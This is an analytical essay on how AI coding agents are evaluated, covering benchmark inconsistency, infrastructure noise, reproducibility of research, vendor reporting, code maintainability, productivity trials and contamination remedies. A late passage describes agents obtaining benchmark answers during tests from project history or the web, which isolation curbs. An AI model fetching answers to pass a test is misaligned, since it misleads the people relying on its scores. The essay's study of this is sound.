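For most tasks, Devstral-2 either succeeded on all five attempts or failed on all five. It solved 63.5% of tasks on average. If every task were equally hard for it, it would have solved about 10% of them five times in a row, but it did so on 49.1%. It solved 76.2% at least once in five attempts (pass@5). So in a typical set of five attempts, it solved about 49 of every 100 tasks every time, failed 24 every time, and had mixed results on the other 27. DeepSWE-preview was less consistent. In one scaffold, it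 averaged 34.4% but solved only 15.5% of tasks five times in a row.

These are fairly weak models, but newer ones are also inconsistent on hard tasks. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, examined public results from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Each agent had attempted every task five times. The table leaves out attempts that failed for technical reasons.

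| Model | Tasks passed on the first run | Tasks passed on every run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 | 34 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 22 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 | 8 |

Fable 5.1 passed nine more tasks than Opus 5 on the first run, but the two tied when counting only the tasks each passed on every run. The teams that submitted these results chose their own scaffolds and settings, so the table compares whole agents, not just models.

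Of the 180 first-run passes, 68 (38%) were followed by at least one failure in the later runs. Most of these passes were probably not lucky guesses, since even an agent with a 90% chance of passing a task would fail at least one of four further attempts 34% of the time. Sediqin and colleagues also point out that when results varied, the recorded pass was better than the average of the repeats. This is inevitable with pass-or-fail scores, because a pass can only change to a failure.

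Five runs are also a small sample for measuring consistency. Sediqin and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two rounds on another benchmark, which covers professional work. Its results varied between runs on 25% of 87 tasks in one round and on 46% of 50 tasks drawn from the same 87 in the other.

*SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests coding agents on work other than fixing reported issues, found a similar gap when agents attempted each task three times. They typically solved two to three times as many tasks in at least one attempt as in all three. A company that reports only the tasks its agent solved at least once makes the agent look far more dependable than it is.

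### Changes in the test machine

Some variation comes from the computer the agent works on. In early 2026 Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own machines and got scores that didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of technical errors, mostly unrelated to the model. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system shut down any task that exceeded this amount even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system enforced the limit less strictly.

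In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic tested how much this mattered by running the same Claude model in the same scaffold with six levels of resources, from the strict allowance to no limit.

| Resources | Technical errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limit | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the allowance | 2.1% | No clear difference |
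| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Raising the limit to as much as three times the allowance mostly prevented crashes on tasks that the agent would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the success rate rose by almost four points while technical errors fell by only 1.6, so the agent was also solving tasks in ways that the tighter limits had ruled out. For example, when asked to fit a statistical model, some models start by installing many data-analysis libraries. Under a tight limit, the machine runs out of memory before they have written any code. Other models write the mathematics themselves, which takes far less memory. The limit therefore affects how the models rank as well as how well they all do.

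The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. With five times the memory, scores on 227 tasks rose by 1.54 points. Anthropic attempted each task ten times but reports no significance test for this result. Its staff also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, perhaps because the model responds more slowly when many people use it, but they did not measure this. Anthropic recommends treating leads of less than three points with suspicion unless the test conditions are known to match.

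The developers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to set resource limits. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, every task has an eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely reach. The first part of the version number now changes whenever an update makes old scores invalid, so that users know when to rerun their agents.

Tasks can also stop working as the software around them changes. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) published repairs to 28 tasks. Pass rates rose most on tasks that agents had failed because of such changes, unsuitable resource limits or faulty instructions. Some of the repaired tasks had never been solved before. A paper that attributed those failures to the models' limits would have been wrong.

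### Changes in the model

When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can update the model without researchers noticing, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 in 2023. Companies therefore offer dated versions, and OpenAI promises not to change these in ways that affect their output. Angermeir and colleagues wanted to test that promise in their study of published research, but too few of the papers used a dated version.

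Companies also withdraw old models. Angermeir and colleagues examined 18 studies closely and found that five relied on models that were no longer available. One of the five ran most of its experiments on code-davinci-002, an early OpenAI coding model, so nobody outside OpenAI can repeat those experiments. Open models do not have this problem, because anyone can keep a copy.

### Can other researchers repeat published studies?

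At ICSE 2026, Angermeir and colleagues presented the most direct test. They began with 78 articles from ICSE 2024 that reported experiments with language models, then added seven from the 2024 Automated Software Engineering conference (ASE) that had an official badge for their artifacts. An artifact is the code, data and instructions that researchers publish so that others can repeat their work.

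Of the 85 articles, 35 came with no code or data, and another 15 had artifacts too incomplete to repair. Angermeir and colleagues tried to repeat only studies that used OpenAI's models, which 69 of the articles did. Of these, 18 seemed to have everything needed, but the team could get only five to run. The others had missing scripts, calls to nonexistent modules, conflicting library versions or retired models. To keep the test independent, the team didn't ask the original researchers for help, which might have got more of the studies running.

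The team ran each of the five studies up to 30 times, with a spending limit of $500 per study. They estimated the range that covered 95% of the new results, and counted a published figure as reproduced if it fell within this range. Two studies were partly reproduced, and the other three were not reproduced. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | Published result | Range of the new results |
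|---|---|---|
| Translating Python programs correctly | 79.9% | 45.6–55.3% |
| Translating Go programs correctly | 85.5% | 50.1–54.5% |
| Summarising Java code (score) | 16.96 | 18.95–19.63 |
| Summarising PHP code (score) | 19.99 | 16.62–17.01 |
| Writing a correct text-search pattern at the first attempt | 11.8% | 7.5–9.2% |
| Detecting vulnerabilities (share of warnings that were right) | 75.2% | 53.1–81.5% |
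| Sorting OpenStack log messages into groups | 96.8% | 97.1–99.0% |

Translation scores fell by about 30 points, code summaries improved for Java but got worse for Python and PHP, and log sorting improved slightly. For updates within the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families, these results do not support the assumption researchers sometimes make that old results are a lower limit because models keep improving. They are weak evidence about much newer models.

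The change in the code-summary study is more serious than it looks in the table, because it reverses the study's conclusion for two of the three languages. The study was meant to show that adding certain information to the prompt produced better summaries than a simpler prompt. In the new runs, the method was still slightly better for Java but worse for Python and PHP.

The causes of these changes are unclear. The translation study did not give its exact version of GPT-4, so the team used one from June 2023. They also had to rebuild the software that runs the translated programs in five languages, and a fault in it could also have lowered the success rate. The text-search study had used a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, but the team ran a later one. Only the log study's code clearly specified an exact model version. Its repeat came closest to the published results, but one case is weak evidence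 that specifying the version made the difference.

The test for reproduction is also easier to pass when results are unstable. Most of the vulnerability study's figures counted as reproduced, partly because some of the new results varied widely. In one set-up, the share of warnings that were correct ranged from 50% to 82% over 30 runs, so a published figure of either 60% or 80% would have passed. In the log study, by contrast, some figures failed although they were less than one percentage point outside the range.

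Angermeir and colleagues therefore provide strong evidence that most of these studies can't be rerun from what their authors published. Their evidence about how often the findings would hold is much weaker, because only five studies ran.

### Which details do papers leave out?

In a larger study, *Large Language Models for Software Engineering: A Reproducibility Crisis*, Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025) looked for obstacles to repeating the research in 640 papers from 2020 to 2025, but did not try to repeat it. They took 394 papers from the review by Hou and colleagues and 246 from three leading conferences, ICSE 2025, ASE 2024 and FSE 2025. They read each paper, opened its artifacts and recorded seven kinds of problems.

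| Problem | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Restricted access, or missing or unclear licences | 35.9% |
| Missing, incomplete or unusable code | 35.5% |
| No exact versions of models, data or libraries | 32.2% |
| Incomplete description of the computing environment | 21.1% |
| Missing prompts, settings or model files | 9.2% |
| Unavailable or poorly described data | 8.0% |
| Poor instructions | 3.6% |
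| None of these | 13.3% |

Some of these rates are probably too low. Siddiq and colleagues counted only 59 papers as having problems with the model details, but they report elsewhere that 199 papers did not give their exact prompts, which is such a problem by their own definition. They also found that 572 papers did not mention the hardware used. The share of papers without problems, 13.3%, is therefore probably too high.

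A study can sometimes be repeated despite these problems. A paper that uses a commercial model counts as having restricted access, although anyone willing to pay may be able to use the same model. Researchers can often guess a missing library version. However, the code from a paper that passes every check might still fail to run.

The share of papers with code problems fell from 44% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, while the share without exact versions rose from 12.5% in 2022 to 41% in 2025. The earlier papers include preprints and papers from many venues, while most of the later ones come from three leading conferences that formally check artifacts. This difference may partly explain the improvement in code. The rise in missing versions is harder to explain this way, since stricter conferences would presumably have fewer such problems.

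Other reviews found similar gaps. Half of the 177 ICSE papers reviewed by Williams and colleagues reported the settings used to generate answers, although the share rose from 31% in 2023 to 58% in 2025. Only 29 of the 85 articles examined by Angermeir and colleagues gave the temperature, and eight identified the model only as "ChatGPT" or "LLM". Anyone trying to repeat one of those eight studies would have to guess among models with very different abilities.

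### What does an artifact badge guarantee?

Many conferences award badges to papers with good artifacts. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) has an "available" badge for artifacts stored in a public archive. Its "functional" badge means that reviewers could run the artifact, and its "reusable" badge means that the artifact is also documented well enough for others to build on. None of these badges means that anyone has confirmed the paper's results. ACM has a separate, much rarer badge for that.

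Williams and colleagues found that 18.6% of the ICSE papers on language models had an "available" badge, compared with 41.4% of the other papers from the same years. Nine of the papers on language models had broken links to artifacts, including two with "available" badges.

Angermeir and colleagues found that about half of the "reusable" artifacts did not meet the ACM's requirements a year later. Of those that failed, four were incomplete, three did not work and one had inadequate instructions. Most of the artifacts had not changed since the conferences, so some of the faults may have existed when reviewers approved them. Other artifacts may have stopped working because a library or a model had changed.

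Siddiq and colleagues found badges on 63 of the 640 papers they examined, and more than half of those 63 were from 2025.

| Problem in papers from 2025 | With a badge (34 papers) | Without a badge (135 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Access or licences | 18% | 46% |
| Code | 21% | 34% |
| Computing environment | 12% | 24% |
| Exact versions | 50% | 39% |

Papers with badges did better on everything except specifying exact library versions. There were so few of them that only the difference in access and licences is clearly larger than chance. Missing versions may have been recorded more often for these papers because the problem can only be seen when the code is published.

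Siddiq and colleagues also write that over 40% of the "functional" artifacts from 2024 and 2025 fail within months. But they describe inspecting files, not rerunning the artifacts over time, and the figure is close to the share of these artifacts without exact versions (11 of 24), so it is better read as the share at risk of failing. A badge is still some evidence that the code exists and once ran, but a reader cannot assume that it still runs or that it produces the published numbers.

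### How do AI companies report their own results?

AI companies' announcements reach far more people than research papers do, and they are harder for outsiders to check. Some important warnings appear only in footnotes, such as those about memorization in the announcements of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. To judge how much the memorization matters, a reader needs to know how many tasks were affected and what the model scored on the rest.

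Companies also report results on their own private benchmarks. Ganhotra gives several examples from 2026. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but gave no scores for other companies' models and did not describe the tasks or how it had checked them. Anthropic compared Opus 4.7 only with its previous model on an internal coding test. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, led its announcement of Composer 2.5 with results from its own benchmark, CursorBench.

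Private tasks are less likely to have leaked into training data, but outsiders cannot check for overly strict tests, count the tasks or calculate a margin of error. OpenAI's 4.6-point gain would be within the margin of error with 100 tasks but well outside it with 2,000.

Tables that compare rival models often combine results from different tests. In the four launches from September 2026 that Marie examined, the scores on DeepSWE were 67.4% for Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3. Each company tested its own model under its own conditions, so these scores can't be read as a ranking. The top three are also within two tasks of one another on the 113-task benchmark, while the margin of error on a single run would be about eight points.

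The companies copied much of the rest of their tables. Google and Meta said on separate pages that they had taken many of their rivals' scores from leaderboards or the rivals' own announcements. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra repeats a row of four Terminal-Bench scores from Anthropic's table and adds one from Google's. Marie sees nothing wrong with reusing a published score if the source is clear and the test was the same, but the conditions often differed. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, Claude Opus 5's score is 75.4% in Anthropic's and Google's tables but 68.3% in Meta's.

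The gap between Anthropic's and Meta's scores for Opus 5 on AutomationBench (26.9% and 50.3%) is large enough to reverse a ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 19.6% and 46.7% in the same two tables, so Opus 5 is ahead in both. But someone who compared Anthropic's score for Opus 5 with Meta's score for GPT-5.6 Sol would conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead by almost 20 points.

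## What can the studies say about long-term use?

A benchmark task ends when the tests pass, but a company that accepts a patch may keep the code for years. Other people have to review it, understand it and update it when requirements change. Two patches can pass the same tests and differ greatly in how much effort this later work takes.

A task from FrontierCode, a benchmark described below, illustrates the problem. A C++ program printed warnings in many places, and the agent had to send them all through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, which writes to the standard error stream. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. The output was correct, so a test of the program's present behaviour cannot catch the flaw. But if a developer later changes the function to write to a file, only the first line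 of each of these warnings will go to the file, and the rest will still appear on the screen.

### Would the maintainers accept the patch?

Researchers can assess these burdens by asking the people who would bear them. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit research organisation, paid four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review AI-written patches for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch into the project's main code, and METR did not tell them who or what had written it.

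Reviewers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The reviewers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores.

METR also reports an unadjusted gap of 35 points. Together, the two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers accepted their patches on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. On the adjusted figures, maintainers would reject about two in five of the patches that pass, a share that METR's summary describes as roughly half.

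The size of the gap is less certain than METR's error margins suggest, because they leave out the uncertainty in the 68%. That figure comes from only 47 human patches, so its margin of error is about 13 points, which alone could put the gap between 16 and 30 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, where a single maintainer made all the decisions.

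Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, so the tests were too weak. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, and GPT-5 did much worse on quality than the Claude models.

The agents were at a disadvantage because they had one attempt, while human contributors usually revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. But the maintainers overlooked missing tests that they would normally ask for, which favoured the agents. METR counted every patch that failed the hidden tests as one the maintainers would reject, although later audits found many over-strict tests in Verified.

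The METR study suggests that the test scores of agents from 2024 and 2025 overstated how many of their patches a project would accept without changes. METR does not conclude that agents are unable to write acceptable code, and expects that better prompts would solve many of the quality problems. The maintainers were predicting which patches would cause trouble, and nobody followed the accepted ones to see whether those predictions were right.

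FrontierCode tries to turn such judgements into rules that a program can apply to any new model. Its maker, Cognition, sells a coding agent called Devin. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 open-source developers wrote the original 150 tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Besides using the usual hidden tests, the grading runs the agent's own new tests on the old code, where they should fail, since a test that passes before the fix does not test the fix. It also checks that the patch changes only what it needs to, and a language model judges style and design.

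The developers marked some criteria as blockers, which a patch must meet to be merged. A patch that misses a blocker scores zero. Any other patch scores the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Claude's patch failed a blocker because of how it handled the multi-line warnings.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks and 43% more blockers than the previous version. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as finding the same bug in a neighbouring part of the code that the request doesn't mention.

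| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

A patch that meets every blocker can still lose points for style, so these scores are not the share of patches that a maintainer would merge. Claude Opus 5.5 must therefore have met all the blockers in at least 45.5% of its attempts, and perhaps in many more.

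The standard may also be higher than the projects' own. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers found faults in the originals. Some of those merged changes might therefore fail. Scores for ordinary human contributors would make the models' scores easier to interpret, since METR's maintainers turned down nearly a third of the human patches they saw.

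Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders cannot audit them as they did SWE-Bench Pro's. Cognition also has a commercial interest in persuading people that agents still need better products around them. FrontierCode is useful for comparing how well models meet standards that experienced maintainers consider important for the future of their code. Like METR's study, it evaluates code only up to the point of merging.

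### Can an agent keep building on its own code?

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents build on their own earlier code. ("Slop" is slang for low-quality AI output produced in bulk.) The benchmark has 36 programming problems, each with three to eight steps, for a total of 196 steps. At each step, the agent receives a new description and the code it wrote earlier, but no record of its earlier conversation.

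In one problem, the agent writes a tool for searching source code. The first version has to handle only Python. The second step adds JavaScript and C++, the third searches based on the structure of the code, the fourth automatic corrections, and the fifth three more languages. The descriptions specify only what the program should do, so the agent has to choose the design. An agent that wrote Python-specific code throughout the first version has to rewrite much of it later.

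The original study tested 15 models, and GPT-5.5 did best. By late November 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page also had results for newer models. Snorkel AI helps fund the benchmark.

| What counts as solving a step | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Passing all tests, including those from earlier steps | 14.8% | 16.3% |
| Passing all tests for the new step | 28.1% | 31.6% |
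| Passing the basic tests for the new step | 66.8% | 69.4% |

Under the strictest rule, the newer model solved 32 steps, only three more than the older one. In the original study, no agent got through a whole problem without failing a test.

The strict rule is severe because an uncorrected mistake at the second step counts against every later one. The contrast with the last row shows that the agents usually did what the description explicitly asked for and failed on cases they had to infer. Some of the hidden tests for those cases may be unfair, as many were in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, and one unfair test early in a problem would make the rest unsolvable. However, Orlanski and colleagues reviewed every problem and judged them all solvable.

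They also measured how the code changed. One measure, erosion, shows how far a program's complexity has collected in a few tangled functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and rises with every "if" or loop. Each function gets a weight:

weight = complexity × √(number of lines)

Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and ten small functions with a complexity of 2 and 25 lines each. The large function weighs 20 × √100 = 200, and the small ones weigh 2 × √25 = 10 each, or 100 together. Erosion is 200/300, or 0.67, close to the agents' average of 0.68.

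Erosion increased during 77% of the agents' attempts. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps. It wrote seven nearly identical pieces of code to handle seven command-line options instead of one helper function.

The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated or match a list of wasteful patterns. Orlanski and colleagues compared both measures with 473 Python projects on GitHub.

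| Code | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| Human projects | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| All agents in the original study | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.5, ordinary prompt | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5, told which bad habits to avoid | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra at its highest-scoring setting | 0.56 | 0.16 |

Orlanski and colleagues emphasise that agents' code is twice as eroded as human code and more than twice as verbose. The last two rows show how much this depends on the prompt and the model. A prompt listing habits to avoid brought GPT-5.5's erosion below the human average, and GPT-6 Astra's code is less verbose than the average human project. With that prompt, however, GPT-5.5 solved 18 steps instead of 29, and most models' code still got worse from step to step.

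The comparison with people is also uneven. Orlanski and colleagues based their list of wasteful patterns partly on habits they had seen in agents, so it may miss bad habits that are more common among people. Their conclusion that agents' code erodes five times as fast as people's is also based on different kinds of change. Each step in the benchmark adds a major feature to a small, new program, while the human figures come from up to 30 commits sampled from each project's history.

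The agents did worse at later steps, but this may be because those steps are harder, not because the agents' own code got in the way. Giving agents well-designed code at the same late step would help separate these causes, but the benchmark deliberately leaves this out. Its results support the conclusion that, without human review, the agents tested in 2026 rarely extended a program several times without a fault. The benchmark did not test how agents would do if a developer reviewed the design after each step.

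### Is AI-assisted code harder for other people to change?

Experiments in which one developer's code is handed to another can answer this more directly. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports one in which 151 people, nearly all professional developers, worked on a Java web application. In the first phase, participants added a feature, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second phase, 75 new participants each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI.

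The second group's completion times and the quality of its results did not differ significantly between code originally written with AI and code written without it. Borg and colleagues found no consistent sign that AI had made the code harder to maintain.

That does not show that there was no effect. They had planned for 128 people in the second phase but had only 75. This gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation, but only a 17% chance of detecting one of a fifth. If the standard deviation of completion times was two hours, for example, they would probably have detected a difference of 80 minutes but missed one of 25. The times were also imprecise, because about half of all participants did not finish in one sitting and many of these later estimated how long they had spent.

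Borg and colleagues also didn't assign AI use at random in the first phase. They gave the AI condition to people who already liked working with AI, and this group included more Java beginners than the group without AI. They adjusted for Java skill and AI experience in part of the analysis, but other differences between the groups could hide a harmful or helpful effect.

The experiment ran from October 2024 to January 2025, before most developers used agents. Its results support only the conclusion that one round of work with the assistants of that time did not make the next change dramatically harder. It did not test what happens after fifty rounds, or when nobody has read most of the code.

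*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed real projects for longer. It studied 806 GitHub projects that had started using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. It identified these projects by their Cursor configuration files and matched them with 1,380 similar projects that had no such files.

The comparison uses a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose projects with Cursor go from 1,000 new lines a month to 1,500, while similar projects without it go from 1,000 to 1,200. The estimated effect of Cursor is the difference between the two increases, or 300 lines a month. This removes the effect of anything that changed for all projects alike, but it works only if the two groups would have developed in the same way without Cursor. He and colleagues checked that the groups had developed in the same way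 in the months before adoption.

| Outcome | Average change after adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved changes) | +3%, could be chance |
| Lines added | +29% |
| Duplicated lines | +7%, could be chance |
| Warnings from an automated code checker | +30% |
| Code complexity | +42% |

The gain in speed did not last. In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines as expected, but after two months the effect had disappeared. The warnings and the complexity stayed. (The paper's discussion section gives the rise in complexity as 25%, but its results table has 42%.)

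Much of the rise in warnings and complexity came from having more code. When He and colleagues followed the growth of each project more closely, complexity was about 9% higher than in comparable projects without Cursor, and warnings were no higher. Cursor users in this period therefore accumulated warnings at about the usual rate for the amount of code they wrote.

He and colleagues also estimate that complexity slows later work, and describe a self-reinforcing cycle. A 42% rise in complexity would reduce the lines added by about 22%, according to the coefficients in their table. Complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel the initial gain from Cursor, so it can't be the main reason the gain disappeared. They suggest that many developers tried Cursor enthusiastically, became frustrated and stopped using it. Consistent with this, projects whose developers kept editing their Cursor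 configuration continued to add code faster.

The median project had only three contributors, so the projects may not be typical of those at companies. Developers who adopted Cursor may also have already been planning a burst of work, which matching cannot fully rule out. Still, the study gives reasonable evidence that adopting an agent in 2024 or early 2025 left small open-source projects with more complicated code for at least six months. It does not measure whether the developers found that code harder to work with. Its results are compatible with those of Borg and colleagues, since an effect too small to notice in one handover can add up over hundreds of changes.

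### Do experienced developers work faster with AI?

More complicated code might be worth having if AI saves developers enough time. In early 2025, METR's Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues tested for time savings among 16 experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. The developers listed their planned tasks, and the researchers randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI.

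According to Fortune, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, as METR (2026) restates in its account of a second trial. The 95% range was 2% to 39% longer, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. The gap between the developers' beliefs and the measured times is the more lasting result, because many surveys of AI's benefits rely on such beliefs.

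The second trial began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. It covered more than 800 tasks in 143 projects.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, February to June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

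METR considers the new figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. One compared it to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. Some developers refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI.

Holding back even a few tasks from a trial can change the result a great deal. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would take equally long without AI, and AI saves 4% of the time on 90 of them and 90% on the other ten. The true saving is 12.6%. If the developer submits only the first 90 tasks, the trial will measure a saving of 4%, even if it randomises those tasks carefully.

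Other problems affected the measurements. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their hours hard to count. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to accept tedious assignments. It believes AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but treats its data as very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

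*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, tried to correct for the missing tasks and developers and estimated a speed-up of about 20%. It deliberately uses assumptions that favour a large effect and does not present the figure as a best guess.

Larger trials have had fewer problems of this kind because they began when few developers refused to work without AI. Borg and colleagues summarise three, with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with access to GitHub Copilot, which then mainly completed lines of code, finished 26% more tasks a week over two to eight months. The researchers did not measure code quality directly.

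A randomised trial of this type can show how long certain developers take to finish a task with the tools of a certain year. It doesn't measure any work that follows, so if AI saves an hour today but creates two hours of extra work for someone else next spring, the trial records a saving of an hour.

### What does a successful rewrite prove?

Reports from 2026 describe projects far larger than anything in these studies. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes converting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from about 535,000 lines of Zig to Rust. The conversion took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, led most of the work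 and estimated the AI bill at about $120,000.

By July 2026, agents had handled half a million lines of code at least once, and one success is enough to disprove the claim, based on SWE-bench's small bug fixes, that they could not. No average score could establish this, because a low average is compatible with an occasional great success.

These two successes don't show how often such projects succeed. Teams whose rewrites fail have little reason to publish an account, so readers don't know whether these two are typical or rare exceptions. The organisations involved also benefit from reports of success. GitHub sells Copilot, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025.

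The claimed savings are also uncertain because GitHub's engineer only estimated that the same work would once have taken a whole team a year or two. Nobody did it the old way for comparison, and METR's first trial showed that experienced developers can badly misjudge how much time they save. An error like theirs would matter little here, because the saving would be large even if the old method had taken only half as long as the engineer thought.

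Rewriting an existing program is also an unusually good task for an agent, because the old program gives the right answer for almost any input and a team can compare the new version's output with it. Most development has no existing program to check against. SlopCodeBench tests whether an agent can make good decisions about requirements it has not seen, whereas a rewrite only requires it to preserve decisions that people have already made.

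The Bun conversion took eleven days, a rate of nearly 49,000 lines of the old program a day, which is far more than one engineer can read carefully. Its maintainers must therefore rely heavily on tests and agents to understand the new version. That may work well, but evidence would have to come from later records, such as how many faults users report, how long repairs take, and whether a newcomer can make a change safely. By December 2026 the conversion was only about five months old.

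### Why does the evidence age so quickly?

Researchers who study long-term effects have to wait for them to appear, and the models change in the meantime. A five-year study of maintenance that began when ChatGPT came out would end in November 2027. Its results would be about code from GPT-3.5 and would take more time to publish.

| Study | AI tested | How far it follows the code |
|---|---|---|
| Borg and colleagues | Assistants of late 2024 | One later change |
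| He and colleagues | Cursor, adopted from January 2024 to March 2025 | About six months |
| METR's merge study | Models from mid-2024 to September 2025 | One review |
| METR's second trial | Tools available from August 2025 | Until the task is finished |
| Orlanski and colleagues | Models of late 2025 and 2026 | Three to eight steps |

The study that followed real projects the longest used some of the oldest tools. SlopCodeBench is the easiest to keep up to date, since anyone can run a new model on it within days, but all its steps together amount to little work compared with years of maintenance. Researchers can only slightly reduce this trade-off between long follow-up and current tools, because there is no two-year-old code to examine from a model released last month.

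Newer models could change the results in either direction. They may write cleaner code, as GPT-6 Astra's low verbosity suggests, and may be able to tidy up earlier models' code. But developers give stronger agents larger jobs and review less of the output, so the total amount of poorly understood code could grow even if each part is better.

Some of the older findings stay relevant because a company can replace a model quickly but still has the code that the model wrote. The projects that adopted Cursor in 2024 still have to maintain any code from that time that they have not rewritten, whichever model they use now.

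## Which remedies have been proposed, and do they work?

No change of method can show today how this year's AI-written code will hold up in five years, but many of the other problems are easier to treat. Researchers have proposed ways to keep answers away from models, catch bad tests and make reports more complete, and they have tried several of them. They have proposed the most remedies for contamination, partly because no single safeguard stops every form of it.

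### Which safeguard stops which leak?

Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five types, ordered so that the safeguard that stops one type does not stop the next. The table adapts their scheme to bug-fix benchmarks.

| Type | What reaches the model | Example | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The task or its answer, even if reworded | A copy of the benchmark on GitHub | Keeping the tasks private |
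| Derivative | The material the task came from | The original bug report and its discussion | Using sources that the model cannot have seen |
| Temporal | What happened afterwards | A later release that contains the fix | Using tasks from after the training cut-off |
| Distributional | Many tasks of the same pattern | Thousands of similar bug fixes | Altering the tasks and comparing scores |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test itself | The fix in the project's history or on the web | Isolating the test machine and reading the agent's log |

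To separate the first two types, Angulo and colleagues ask whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. For SWE-bench, it mostly would not have. Its bug reports and fixes were public before the benchmark existed, so they would be in the training data even if nobody had published the list of tasks.

The fourth type is the hardest to identify, because a model trained on thousands of similar bugs may simply be good at fixing them. Angulo and colleagues set no threshold. They want researchers to choose alterations before the test, such as new names or numbers, and to report the scores on the original and altered tasks with margins of error. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, that is evidence, though not proof, that the model relies on a familiar pattern.

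For the fifth type, they do not accept instructing the model not to look for answers, because this safeguard works only if the model follows the instruction. Isolation has some of the clearest evidence of any remedy. Blocking GitHub lowered a leading model's score on SWE-Bench Pro by nearly 16 points. However, isolation makes the test somewhat less realistic, because developers normally work with web access.

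### Keeping tasks private

A private benchmark built from public projects prevents only direct contamination, while one built from private code, such as the 276 startup tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, also prevents most derivative and temporal contamination. Models score lower on those tasks than on the public ones, but the gap doesn't show how much using private code helped, because the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways.

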